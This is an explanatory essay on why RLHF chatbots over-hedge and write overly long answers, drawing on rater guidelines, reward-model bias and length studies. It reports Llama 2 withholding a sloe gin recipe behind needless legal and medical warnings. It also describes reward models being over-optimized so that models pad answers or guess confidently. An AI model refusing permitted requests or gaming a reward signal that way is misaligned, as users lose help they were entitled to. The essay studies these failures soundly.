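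There are two reasons not to rely heavily on these figures. First, people tend to hedge when they know less, and if models do the same, raters may have rejected hedged texts because the content was worse. Second, the analysis pools datasets whose raters worked under different guidelines. Two of the datasets came from OpenAI, which usually gave raters detailed instructions, and one came from Anthropic, which gave its early crowdworkers much less guidance. The fourth was partly or wholly synthetic, as its title indicates. Some of the measured bias could therefore come from instructions, and analyzing each dataset separately would have been more informative.

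Li and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They analyzed real conversations between people and chatbots and found that people clearly disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Admitting a limit doesn't always mean doubting a fact, and may be closer to giving an AI disclaimer. If so, users' preferences are unlikely to be the source of disclaimers either.

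*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes the bias as if it were much larger. It states that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty and argues that RLHF therefore makes models indifferent to truth. The argument is philosophical and offers no new rating data. A gap of about half a percentage point between rejected and chosen texts gives its premise only modest support.

### Reward models and stated confidence

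Reward models can penalize hedging much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model trained on the four datasets to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Plain replies averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies implies that a rater would choose the plain one about 99.7% of the time, whereas the raters' actual preference was close to even.

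Part of this difference is reasonable, because the datasets cover many tasks, while the test used questions with short, definite answers, where hedging is least useful. But the reward model may also have exaggerated a weak tendency in the data. If so, chatbots trained with that model would avoid admitting doubt far more than the raters wanted.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with numerical confidence. The researchers took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the better of two different answers a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

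No new raters took part, so the experiment cannot show what people prefer. Leng and colleagues note that existing comparison data generally lack prompts asking for a confidence score. The reward models therefore probably generalized from some other feature of the data, and rewriting the rater instructions might not have changed that. The researchers instead trained reward models to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Chatbots trained with these reward models usually stated confidence that better matched their accuracy, and they lost little accuracy.

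Leng and colleagues also found that models gave higher confidence scores after RLHF, though the scores did not always become less accurate. When their Llama model answered without writing out its reasoning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank on four of six tests after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model had become more accurate on all four.

Zhou and colleagues made a comparison that bears more directly on OpenAI's claim about InstructGPT. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained with RLHF. Most prompts asked the model to express its certainty. The base and fine-tuned models used more weakening phrases than strengthening ones, while the RLHF model used more strengthening phrases. Llama 2's base and chat versions differed in the same way.

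This is close to the test that OpenAI could have run on InstructGPT. The result is evidence that RLHF does not generally increase hedging, but it does not settle whether it did so in InstructGPT. OpenAI may have changed its rater instructions between models. A count of phrases like "I'm not sure" would also miss much of the hedging in the pumpkin answer, which was mainly a list of factors.

### Stated uncertainty, vagueness and many viewpoints

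Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long an opened jar of pesto keeps in the fridge. It could hedge in three different ways:

- **Stated uncertainty:** "About a week, I think, but I'm not certain."
- **Vagueness:** "It should keep for a while if you store it properly."
- **Many viewpoints:** "Some cooks allow three days, others two weeks, and some go by smell."

A chatbot that states its uncertainty commits to an answer and warns the user that the answer may be wrong. A vague reply is hard to fault because it contains almost no information. A reply that gives many viewpoints may be informative, but it leaves the user to decide among them.

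The evidence that raters dislike hedging is mostly about stated uncertainty, which people can use well when it is accurate. Zhou and colleagues had 25 participants play 50 rounds of a trivia game in which they decided whether to trust an AI's answer. In this version of the game, the AI hedged only when it was wrong, and players learned after each round whether they had decided correctly. They made the right decision 97% of the time. Raters comparing two answers usually get no such feedback, so when one answer sounds less sure, they may never learn that the warning was justified.

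Vagueness is different, because reward models appear to rate it more highly than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with human judgments in 2025 and found a large gap on vague statements. Errors in the reward model could therefore make vague answers more common, even if neither the instructions nor the raters favored them. The cautious prompt in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues probably produced some vagueness as well as stated doubt, and their scores don't separate the two.

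Neither that experiment nor the searches for hedging phrases varied the number of viewpoints in an answer. Raters may like an answer with several viewpoints because it looks thorough and fair, or dislike it because it avoids the question. To find out, researchers could show raters two answers of equal length, one that gives three reasons for a single view and one that gives three views. Half the questions should have clear answers, because people may want several views on a contested topic like abortion but only one on a simple question about making pesto.

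InstructGPT often hedged by presenting several sides of a question. Raters disliked "I'm not sure", but they may have liked the rest of the answer, so their taste could still have caused the hedging. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines at least contain a relevant instruction for controversial topics. But for questions with clear answers, researchers would have to measure both the effect of the instructions and the raters' taste.

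### How a model can be both overconfident and over-qualified

A chatbot can both hedge too much and confidently make things up, so complaints about each can be right even about the same model. A well-calibrated model would express more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. But a model can also learn to add qualifications based on the subject or the expected tone, and then it may surround a false claim with warnings about something else.

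Hosking and colleagues found that people rated Llama 2, a chatbot trained with RLHF, as more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. Yet when asked how to make sloe gin, it warned that this might be tricky, might be illegal in some places, and might involve toxic ingredients in some recipes. It gave no recipe by default. When prompted to be assertive, it began one, but first recommended consulting a medical professional before drinking any alcohol. These warnings were about danger and had little to do with uncertainty about the recipe. The researchers had also used a system prompt instructing Llama 2 to avoid harmful content, so rater instructions were not the only possible source of the warnings.

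Raters could produce this combination if they preferred hedging on some kinds of question but not others. In the earlier worked example, suppose they choose the hedged answer 45% of the time on factual questions and 55% of the time on requests for advice, with equal numbers of each, so that they have no preference on average. At β = 0.1, training would still cut hedging from 20% to 3% on factual questions, where users want to know if the chatbot might be wrong, and raise it from 20% to 65% on requests for advice, where they may just want a suggestion.

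Tests that count only correct answers add to the overconfidence, even without raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" scores a. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is greater than a. Most benchmarks set a at zero, which makes even a very unlikely guess better than "I don't know". In one example of such guessing, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

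Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing honest expressions of uncertainty, and they repeated the case in *Nature* in 2026 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their argument explains why developers who select models by accuracy would favor confident guesses, but not why models over-hedge. It also has little bearing on raters, who can give a well-phrased "I don't know" whatever credit they like.

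Training that does give credit for admitting ignorance can change this behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with an explicit reward for saying "I don't know". The size of the reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. An explicit rule about humility can therefore have a strong effect, at least where a computer applies it and can check the answers.

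The problem persists in more capable models. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which use tools such as web search to complete longer tasks. Some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicting evidence while they worked but gave a wrong final answer without mentioning the conflict. A prompt asking for more humility often made agents admit uncertainty more frequently, but it also reduced their accuracy.

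Raters who are told to reward humility but can't check an answer may end up rewarding a humble tone. They would then favor caveats that sound sensible, including unnecessary ones on easy questions, and give high marks to confident falsehoods they failed to notice. The instruction could therefore increase hedging and still leave the model overconfident about much of what it gets wrong.

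## What did OpenAI say caused ChatGPT's long answers?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and kept restating that it was a language model. OpenAI attributed both habits to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to "well-known over-optimization issues". It did not mention any instruction to be thorough.

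OpenAI's researchers had suspected that their own instructions caused InstructGPT's hedging. For ChatGPT's long answers, OpenAI called the trainers' preference for longer answers a bias, which suggests that it had not asked for them. But the wording doesn't rule that out, because trainers who followed a rule in favor of thoroughness would also have preferred longer answers. OpenAI did want some detail, since the same announcement described InstructGPT as a model trained to follow an instruction and "provide a detailed response". Trainers could have picked up that aim from OpenAI's researchers without a written rule.

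On the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL, John Schulman, the OpenAI cofounder who led the creation of ChatGPT, linked long answers more directly to rater instructions. According to a transcript on Hugging Face, he said that people often prefer longer answers, so developers end up with very verbose ones "if you're not careful with the instructions". He added that developers can also tell raters to reward brevity. He was talking about question answering and similar tasks in general, not about ChatGPT. On this account, the raters' own preference causes the verbosity, and the instructions contribute only by failing to correct it.

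### Preference and over-optimization

Asking raters to choose between a ChatGPT answer and a shortened version of it could, in principle, distinguish OpenAI's two causes. Raters should choose the original if the cause is their preference for long answers, and the shortened version if over-optimization has pushed the chatbot past the length they like. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as using raters as a stand-in for users and a reward model as a stand-in for raters, either of which can take the model further from the real goal. Raters' preference for long answers is a problem with the first stand-in, and over-optimization is a problem with the second.

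Both happen in this invented example. Suppose raters value an answer at 2x − x²/2 points, where x is its length in hundreds of words, so their ideal answer is 200 words long. But the training comparisons only pair 50-word answers with 150-word ones. The longer answer is worth one point more, and under the Bradley–Terry formula raters choose it 73% of the time. A simple reward model trained on these comparisons could add a point for every extra hundred words.

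| Length of answer | Raters' reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.5 | 1 |
| 200 words | 2.0 | 2 |
| 300 words | 1.5 | 3 |
| 400 words | 0.0 | 4 |

The reward model predicts that raters would choose a 400-word answer over a 200-word one 88% of the time, but they would actually do so 12% of the time. If training lengthens the chatbot's answers from 100 words to 400, the raters' preference accounts for the increase from 100 to 200 words, and over-optimization accounts for the rest.

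OpenAI published no comparison showing how much of ChatGPT's verbosity came from raters' preferences and how much from over-optimization. For over-optimization, it cited Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization and Gao and colleagues' simulation, neither of which is about ChatGPT. Research on other models offers some support. According to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), RLHF lengthens answers by much more than the difference in length between the answers raters prefer and those they reject. That finding fits amplification of a mild preference equally well, since both can make a model's answers much longer than those in its training data.

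OpenAI repeated the cycle of comparisons, reward modeling and reinforcement learning several times when training ChatGPT, which is slight evidence that the raters' preference, rather than over-optimization, caused the long answers. Repetition should reduce over-optimization but leave a real preference for length intact. In the invented example, a second round would include 400-word answers, raters would mark them down, and the new reward model would score such answers lower. ChatGPT was still verbose after several rounds. But OpenAI didn't say how many comparisons it collected in each round, and too few would leave the reward model's mistake in place.

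It is also hard to say how much of the preference was for length itself. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) points out that raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers if they are more informative. The launch announcement contains an example. Asked about Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote 45 words about how much he had enjoyed his visit. ChatGPT wrote 180 words, of which the first 23 explained that Columbus died in 1506. Any sensible rater would pick ChatGPT's answer for that correction, but the choice would also count as a preference for an answer four times as long. OpenAI's phrase "look more comprehensive" implies that trainers rewarded the appearance of completeness, which is less defensible, but OpenAI gave no evidence for this.

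### InstructGPT's short demonstrations

The closest published guidance on length discouraged overly long answers. In an excerpt from InstructGPT's rater instructions, Ouyang and colleagues list "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behavior, along with not repeating information from the question. These instructions were for the final evaluations, not for training.

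InstructGPT's demonstrations were also short. On the contractors' own prompts, they averaged 38 tokens, or somewhat under 30 words, with a median of 18 tokens. On customers' prompts, they averaged 88 tokens, with a median of 39. Contractor prompts outnumbered customer prompts by more than eight to one, so the overall average was only about 43 tokens.

These figures are not good evidence that raters liked brevity. For many prompts, a contractor wrote an instruction and several worked examples, and the researchers sampled different examples to make multiple training items. That is why the prompts averaged 437 tokens, more than ten times as long as the answers. Even a rater who prefers long answers will write one word if the task is to label a tweet as positive or negative.

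Demonstrations this short are still unlikely to have caused the "long hedging answers to simple questions" that Ouyang and colleagues reported. The comparisons or the reinforcement learning are more plausible causes, although demonstrations for open-ended questions may have been much longer than average.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue form and mixed it with new conversations that its trainers wrote. It did not publish how long the new messages were or what share of the mix they made up. Even a small share could have affected ChatGPT's style a great deal, because a model learns which length goes with which kind of prompt. A model trained on one-word tweet labels and 200-word conversational replies would tend to label tweets in one word and reply in conversation at about 200 words, rather than give medium-length answers to both.

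The new conversations might have been long even if nobody asked for long answers. Trainers could use model-written suggestions, and accepting a 200-word suggestion takes less effort than writing 200 words or cutting the suggestion to 50.

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's full rater instructions. In February 2023, it released only the portion on political and controversial topics, and Kopytoff, who reported on it, mentions no rule about length. The rest could have contained the old line against rambling, a request for thorough answers, or both.

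Even if the raters' instructions included the old line, it might not have had much effect. It prohibits "overly long" answers, and raters who like comprehensive answers won't consider them overly long. A rule that specified a length, or told raters to choose the shorter of two equally informative answers, would have depended less on raters' taste.

### Judging one message at a time

Schulman gave a fuller explanation in May 2024, and it has more to do with how OpenAI collected ratings than with what it told raters. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcast host Patel suggested that chatbots were wordier than some people want because raters prefer verbose answers. Schulman agreed that biases in the labeling might contribute, in particular one that arises because developers tend to train on one message at a time, not on a full interaction. A clarifying question, or a short reply that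 invites the user to follow up, looks less complete on its own than a message that covers every possibility.

This matches OpenAI's earlier description of ChatGPT's comparisons. The company took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. The trainers may well have seen the conversation up to that point, but the alternatives had no continuation, so they couldn't see how a user would have responded to each one.

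Suppose a user writes that their bike squeaks and asks how to stop it. The squeak probably comes from the brakes, the chain or the saddle, and each would take 80 words to deal with. The chatbot could cover all three in 240 words, or it could ask a 15-word question: "Does it squeak when you pedal, when you brake or when you shift your weight?"

A rater who sees only these two messages has good reason to choose the long one, because it contains the solution and the short one contains no advice. But if the conversation continues, the user replies that it happens when braking, and the chatbot sends the 80 words about brakes. The user has then read 95 words instead of 240, and all the advice applies to their bike. The short reply was better unless answering the question was more trouble than reading another 145 words. With only two possible causes, the difference would shrink to about 65 words,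 and covering both at once might be better.

Reinforcement learning could greatly amplify this effect. Suppose the model starts by asking a clarifying question in 20% of such cases, and raters choose the long reply over the question in 60% of single-message comparisons. By the earlier formula, with β = 0.1, clarifying questions would fall to under 1% of replies. If the same raters, with the same instructions, judged whole conversations and chose the one that began with a question 60% of the time, the rate would rise to 94%.

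Schulman's explanation also fits another limitation that OpenAI listed at the launch. OpenAI said its models usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally they would ask. At least one written rule favored questions, since the InstructGPT excerpt counts asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. But the question about the bike isn't confusing, so that rule would not have helped the short reply. Training had not eliminated questions altogether, since in the first sample conversation OpenAI published with the launch, ChatGPT responds to a user's faulty code by asking for more information.

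Schulman presented this as a possibility and reported no measurements. He also said that people often like the "big info dumps" they get from models, as well as bullet points and structured answers. He was unsure how much of the style was a quirk of training and how much was what people want. Speed might matter too, because someone who waits as an answer appears word by word will want it to get to the point, while someone who receives the whole text instantly may not mind skimming. InstructGPT's raters ranked finished answers, so if ChatGPT's trainers did the same, they had less reason than users to be impatient.

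Patel offered another explanation, that base models tend to keep writing because they rarely encounter a signal to stop. This seems less likely to explain long answers after fine-tuning, because every demonstration shows the model where to stop, and InstructGPT's demonstrations were usually very short.

### Guidance that asks for thorough answers

A year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published its *Model Spec* (2024), which says the assistant should give "thorough and detailed responses that are informative and educational". The same passage warns against uninformative or redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money. A rater who applied both rules would reward a long answer full of useful detail and mark down a padded one.

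OpenAI intended the Model Spec for researchers and raters but had not yet used it in that form. OpenAI did not say which parts came from its earlier rater documentation. In Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, Lambert guesses that the training team had long had a similar document. If so, that document may have asked for thoroughness.

The passage could also be a response to a newer problem. By 2024 users were complaining that OpenAI's models were lazy and left placeholders instead of writing code. Next to the line about thoroughness, OpenAI says that the assistant should take on laborious tasks without complaint. Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, attributed the laziness partly to a training penalty for running out of tokens. His remark concerns only answers that hit a limit, and such a penalty need not affect a padded answer that ends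 in time, though Lambert takes the remark as a sign that OpenAI penalized verbosity.

*Example RLHF guidelines*, from the data vendor Mercor, comes closer to an instruction that would produce long answers. It says an accurate answer must include "all relevant information", which gives raters a reason to mark down a correct but brief reply. It also tells raters who write prompts to keep them open-ended "to encourage detailed responses" and to avoid yes-or-no questions. The prompt rule could lengthen a chatbot's answers even if raters had no preference for length, because the model would get little practice on questions that need only a short answer. Mercor offers the document as an example, and it doesn't show that any developer used these guidelines for a particular chatbot.

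Raters may also misread a rule that isn't about length. In his comparison instructions of June 2023, Lambert says it is important to look for "complete responses", meaning ones that don't break off mid-word or mid-sentence. A hurried rater could take "complete" to mean comprehensive. Lambert's main rule is to choose whatever the rater personally finds more useful. A rater who likes long answers is following that rule by choosing them, which makes taste and instructions hard to separate.

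The reports on Google's guidance don't mention a rule in favor of length. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, describes six-point guidelines for judging helpfulness, with criteria that include specificity, freshness and coherence. Specificity could favor detail, but a short answer can be specific. Search Engine Land's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* describes instructions about tone for employees who rewrote Bard's answers. Google told them to keep responses polite and casual, write in the first person and stay neutral.

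Working conditions at Google could have encouraged raters to judge by appearances anyway. Some contractors had as little as three minutes to check an answer, according to Alba, and the guidelines said that judging helpfulness did not require a rigorous fact check. A rater can quickly see that one answer includes more information, but may not have time to check whether the extra material is correct or useful. Google said that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output.

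By contrast, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant in its early work, according to Coyne. If those raters favored long answers, a detailed rule about thoroughness probably wasn't the reason.

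## How much of a model's length comes from the ratings?

Training on ratings can account for more than half the length of a model's answers. In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230, although raters had chosen the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons. The reward model was much more biased toward long answers than the raters were.

Most researchers who study length have asked how much of a model's apparent improvement after training is just extra length, which is a slightly different question. Their estimates range from about a third to nearly all, depending on the task and how they controlled for length.

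### Comparing summaries at equal length

Two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI had evidence that training on ratings can make a model's output longer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, first by imitating summaries that Reddit users had written and then by reinforcement learning on raters' comparisons. To limit the effect of length, they kept only user-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The models trained on ratings still moved toward the top of that range because raters preferred longer summaries.

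Raters chose the larger model's summaries over the users' own about 70% of the time. To estimate how much of this was due to length, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts raters' choices from who wrote each summary and how long it is:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = s(A) − s(B) + c × ln(length of A / length of B)

P is the probability that raters prefer summary A, s is a score for each summary's source, and c measures how much raters favor length. If c were 1, a summary 20% longer than an equally good rival would win 54.5% of the time. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, leaving only the difference between the sources' scores.

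If the summaries had been equal in length, raters would have preferred the model's about 65% of the time instead of 70%. Length also explained about a third of the model's lead over a model of the same size that was trained only to imitate summaries.

This method probably overstates the effect of length itself. A longer summary can include more of the post, and raters gave the models trained on ratings particularly high marks for coverage. The formula counts any benefit from that extra content as an effect of length.

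The same raters also favored longer text when no trained model was involved. They gave the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and gave the news sites' own highlights, which were a third shorter, 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had been as short as the highlights, so length accounts for about four fifths of the gap. When the researchers read a sample of the most lopsided judgments, they found that many of the highlights left out a key point, which is a good reason to prefer the longer text.

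The reward model had a stronger bias toward length than the raters did. The researchers asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other raters whether the edited versions were better. When an edit made a summary longer, the raters and the larger reward model both preferred it about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, the raters preferred it 76% of the time and the reward model only 63% or 66% (the paper gives both figures). In about 42% of cases in another test, the reward model scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once.

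### Rewarding nothing but length

Unlike summaries, chatbot answers usually have no natural length limit. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal and colleagues used small Llama models to study three kinds of longer answers. For general questions, they used human ratings that OpenAI had collected for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. For technical questions, they used votes from the StackExchange forums. For dialogue, they used a dataset called RLCD, in which a language model had been asked to write a good answer and a bad one, so no person had compared them.

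| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Raters | Forum votes | Language model |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

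To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers from before and after training so that lengths within each group differed by at most 20 tokens. They then compared the average reward of the earlier and later answers in each group. If training had improved the answers in ways other than length, later answers should have scored higher than earlier ones of similar length. For the general questions, reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups.

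The 2% figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to only 15%. Length explained less of the gain for technical answers, possibly because they were already close to the length limit before training.

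The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that contained no information about anyone's preferences:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

For the general questions, the target length was 156 tokens. An answer of that length received a reward of 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens received 0.5. A correct answer and a wrong one of equal length received the same reward.

A panel of language models, standing in for human judges, compared the results with answers from the model before reinforcement learning:

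| Share of comparisons won | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers chosen | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, rewarding length worked about as well as rewarding predicted preference, which could simply mean that the panel liked long answers. The last row of the table supports that explanation only for technical questions, where picking the longest of eight answers did nearly as well as any training. On general questions, the longest answers averaged 141 tokens and did slightly worse than chance, while the model trained with the length formula won 56% of the time with answers of only 118 tokens.

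So training on length must have improved the general answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty. A model can always reach a target length by repeating itself, but the starting model is unlikely to produce repetitive text, so the penalty pushes the trained model to add description instead. Without the penalty, answers to general questions grew to 167 tokens and won only 53% of the time.

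The experiment shows that an improvement in this kind of test is weak evidence that the reward model learned anything beyond a preference for length. People's ratings may still contain other preferences.

### Changing the training and the data

The researchers next tried to stop answers from growing, starting with changes to the reinforcement learning. On general questions, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the panel rated these answers about as highly as the long ones (49% to 51%). More than 100 tokens of the original increase had therefore added nothing the panel valued. But every change to the reinforcement learning still left answers longer than they were before training.

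Changing the comparisons had a larger effect on technical questions. The researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones at each difference in length, then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs. On technical questions, the new reward model no longer scored longer answers higher. Training with it shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the panel preferred them to the longer answers from ordinary training 57% of the time.

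On general questions, balancing the data also removed the reward model's preference for length, but the new model correctly predicted only 52.6% of raters' choices, barely better than a coin toss. The ordinary reward model predicted 61.5% correctly, and always picking the longer answer would have predicted 55.7%. Much of what the ordinary reward model learned from these ratings was therefore probably about length.

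This may have happened because length is easy to learn. When the researchers tracked reward models during training, the models' predictions for most pairs stayed at low confidence. The confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was wrong. If most of the raters' reasons were hard to detect in the text, even a weak tendency to choose longer answers could dominate the reward.

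Larger reward models were only slightly more accurate. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, still lengthened answers in all three settings, though by less than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

### Padding an answer without improving it

None of these experiments fully separates length from content, because longer answers usually contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to change length alone. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions that people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing nothing else, and rewrote that version to be shorter again. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any quirks of GPT-4o's rewriting would affect both.

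Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer, padded version 33.7% of the time. Four reward models, all trained on the same large public collection of comparisons, scored it higher 60.1% of the time on average. A chatbot that always gave the version the reward models scored higher would therefore give people a longer answer they did not prefer on at least 26 of every 100 questions.

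This result doesn't contradict the raters' slight preference for longer answers to general questions, because people can like extra information but dislike extra words. Many of the longer answers in the WebGPT data probably contained more information, while GPT-4o was instructed not to add any.

The rewriting changed more than length, though. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one about "cardiovascular system functionality" and cortisol. Some people may have rejected that version for its jargon rather than its length. The participants also had to explain each choice in writing, which may have made them less likely than ordinary raters to reward an answer for looking thorough.

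The result was different for lists. Reward models scored answers with more structure, such as lists, higher 89.5% of the time, and people mostly preferred the same answers. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. Chatbots' bullet points are therefore more likely than their padding to reflect what people like.

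Bharadwaj and colleagues then added 1,000 artificial comparisons in which a padded answer lost, and trained the reward models further, without asking any rater to change a judgment. The share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the longer version fell by about 15 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward model quality barely changed. But their disagreement with people about individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers also did not train a chatbot to see whether its answers would be shorter.

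### What happens when a reward model exaggerates

If a reward model overestimates a weak preference for length, a chatbot can become much wordier than its raters wanted. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time, but the reward model scores answers as though they had chosen it 60% of the time. With the same starting rate and β as in the earlier examples (20% and 0.1), training would raise the share of long answers to 94%, compared with 36% if the reward model were accurate.

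Now suppose the developer rewrites the instructions, and raters become indifferent to length. The effect on the chatbot depends on how the reward model exaggerates:

- If it multiplies whatever preference is in the data, there is nothing left to multiply, and long answers stay at 20%.
- If it adds a fixed bonus for length, the bonus remains, and long answers still reach 87%. To cancel it, raters would have to choose the longer answer only 42% of the time.

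A developer in the second situation could easily conclude that the instructions had no effect on the length of the chatbot's answers, even though they had changed which answers raters chose.

The experiments with balanced data resemble this test, because balancing the comparisons removes any overall preference for length. On the general and technical questions, the correlation between reward and length disappeared (−0.13 and −0.09), as expected if the reward model had been multiplying a preference in the data. In the dialogue data it barely changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62, which looks more like a fixed bonus for length. Only the general questions used raters' judgments, so this is modest evidence that new instructions about length could have worked for those questions.

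The padding experiment suggests otherwise. Amplifying people's dislike of padding could only make it stronger, but the reward models mostly favored the padded answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked a sample of 2,500 training comparisons and found that length had about the same relationship to raters' choices as in their own experiment. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the raters behind the training data had different tastes from the people in the experiment.

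### Do AI raters prefer longer answers?

Some developers replace human raters with language models, called AI raters. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 favored longer answers more than people did.

The researchers first had a small chatbot write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers in both orders, and they counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. It tended to choose the longer one, and nearly always did when the difference in length was large. But the longer blog posts may also have been better.

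The researchers therefore compared GPT-4's choices with human ratings that Anthropic had published. People also tended to choose longer answers. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they did, but when people chose the shorter answer, it often chose the longer one anyway. The researchers measured this bias by subtracting one rate of disagreement from another:

bias = disagreement when people chose the shorter answer − disagreement when people chose the longer answer

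GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A score of zero would mean that a model disagreed with people equally often in both cases.

Errors in the human ratings alone could produce a score this high. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, and people identify the better answer 75% of the time. They would then be wrong 44% of the time when they chose the shorter answer, but only 12.5% of the time when they chose the longer one. A judge that always picked the better answer would get a bias score of 0.31 without favoring length. Anthropic's data has only one human judgment per pair, so it can't be used to measure how often people made such errors. Saito and colleagues wanted an AI rater to reproduce people's choices, so the gap matters to them even if some of those choices were mistakes.

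Later comparisons suggest that AI raters don't all favor length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the researchers cut off part of an answer, all five chose the longer, complete version at least 88% of the time. For spoken answers, *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model tested tended to choose the longer of two recordings that had been rated equal.

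### Excess length in newer chatbots

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much chatbots write when a very short answer is enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds: unclear messages such as "help" or a row of emoji, factual questions with a single short answer, and requests for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A chatbot's score on a prompt is the number of extra characters it writes:

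excess = max(0, length of the chatbot's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

They took the median for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians. The published results cover 76 models available by the end of 2025, including these:

| Model | Average excess (characters) | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
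| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

The standard is strict. If a user asks for the largest planet in the solar system, the reference answer is "Jupiter", and the reply "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." counts as 43 characters too long. Several leading models have a median excess of 40 to 50 characters on factual questions, so they may often just be answering in a full sentence. Hundreds of extra characters around a one-line command are harder to justify.

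GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest YapBench score of the 76 models, although it comes from the generation that OpenAI called excessively verbose. OpenAI may have made it more concise after ChatGPT's launch, or the early complaints may have been about open-ended questions, which YapBench leaves out. Newer models were only slightly wordier overall. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. OpenAI's main models became much wordier between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, then mostly became more concise again.

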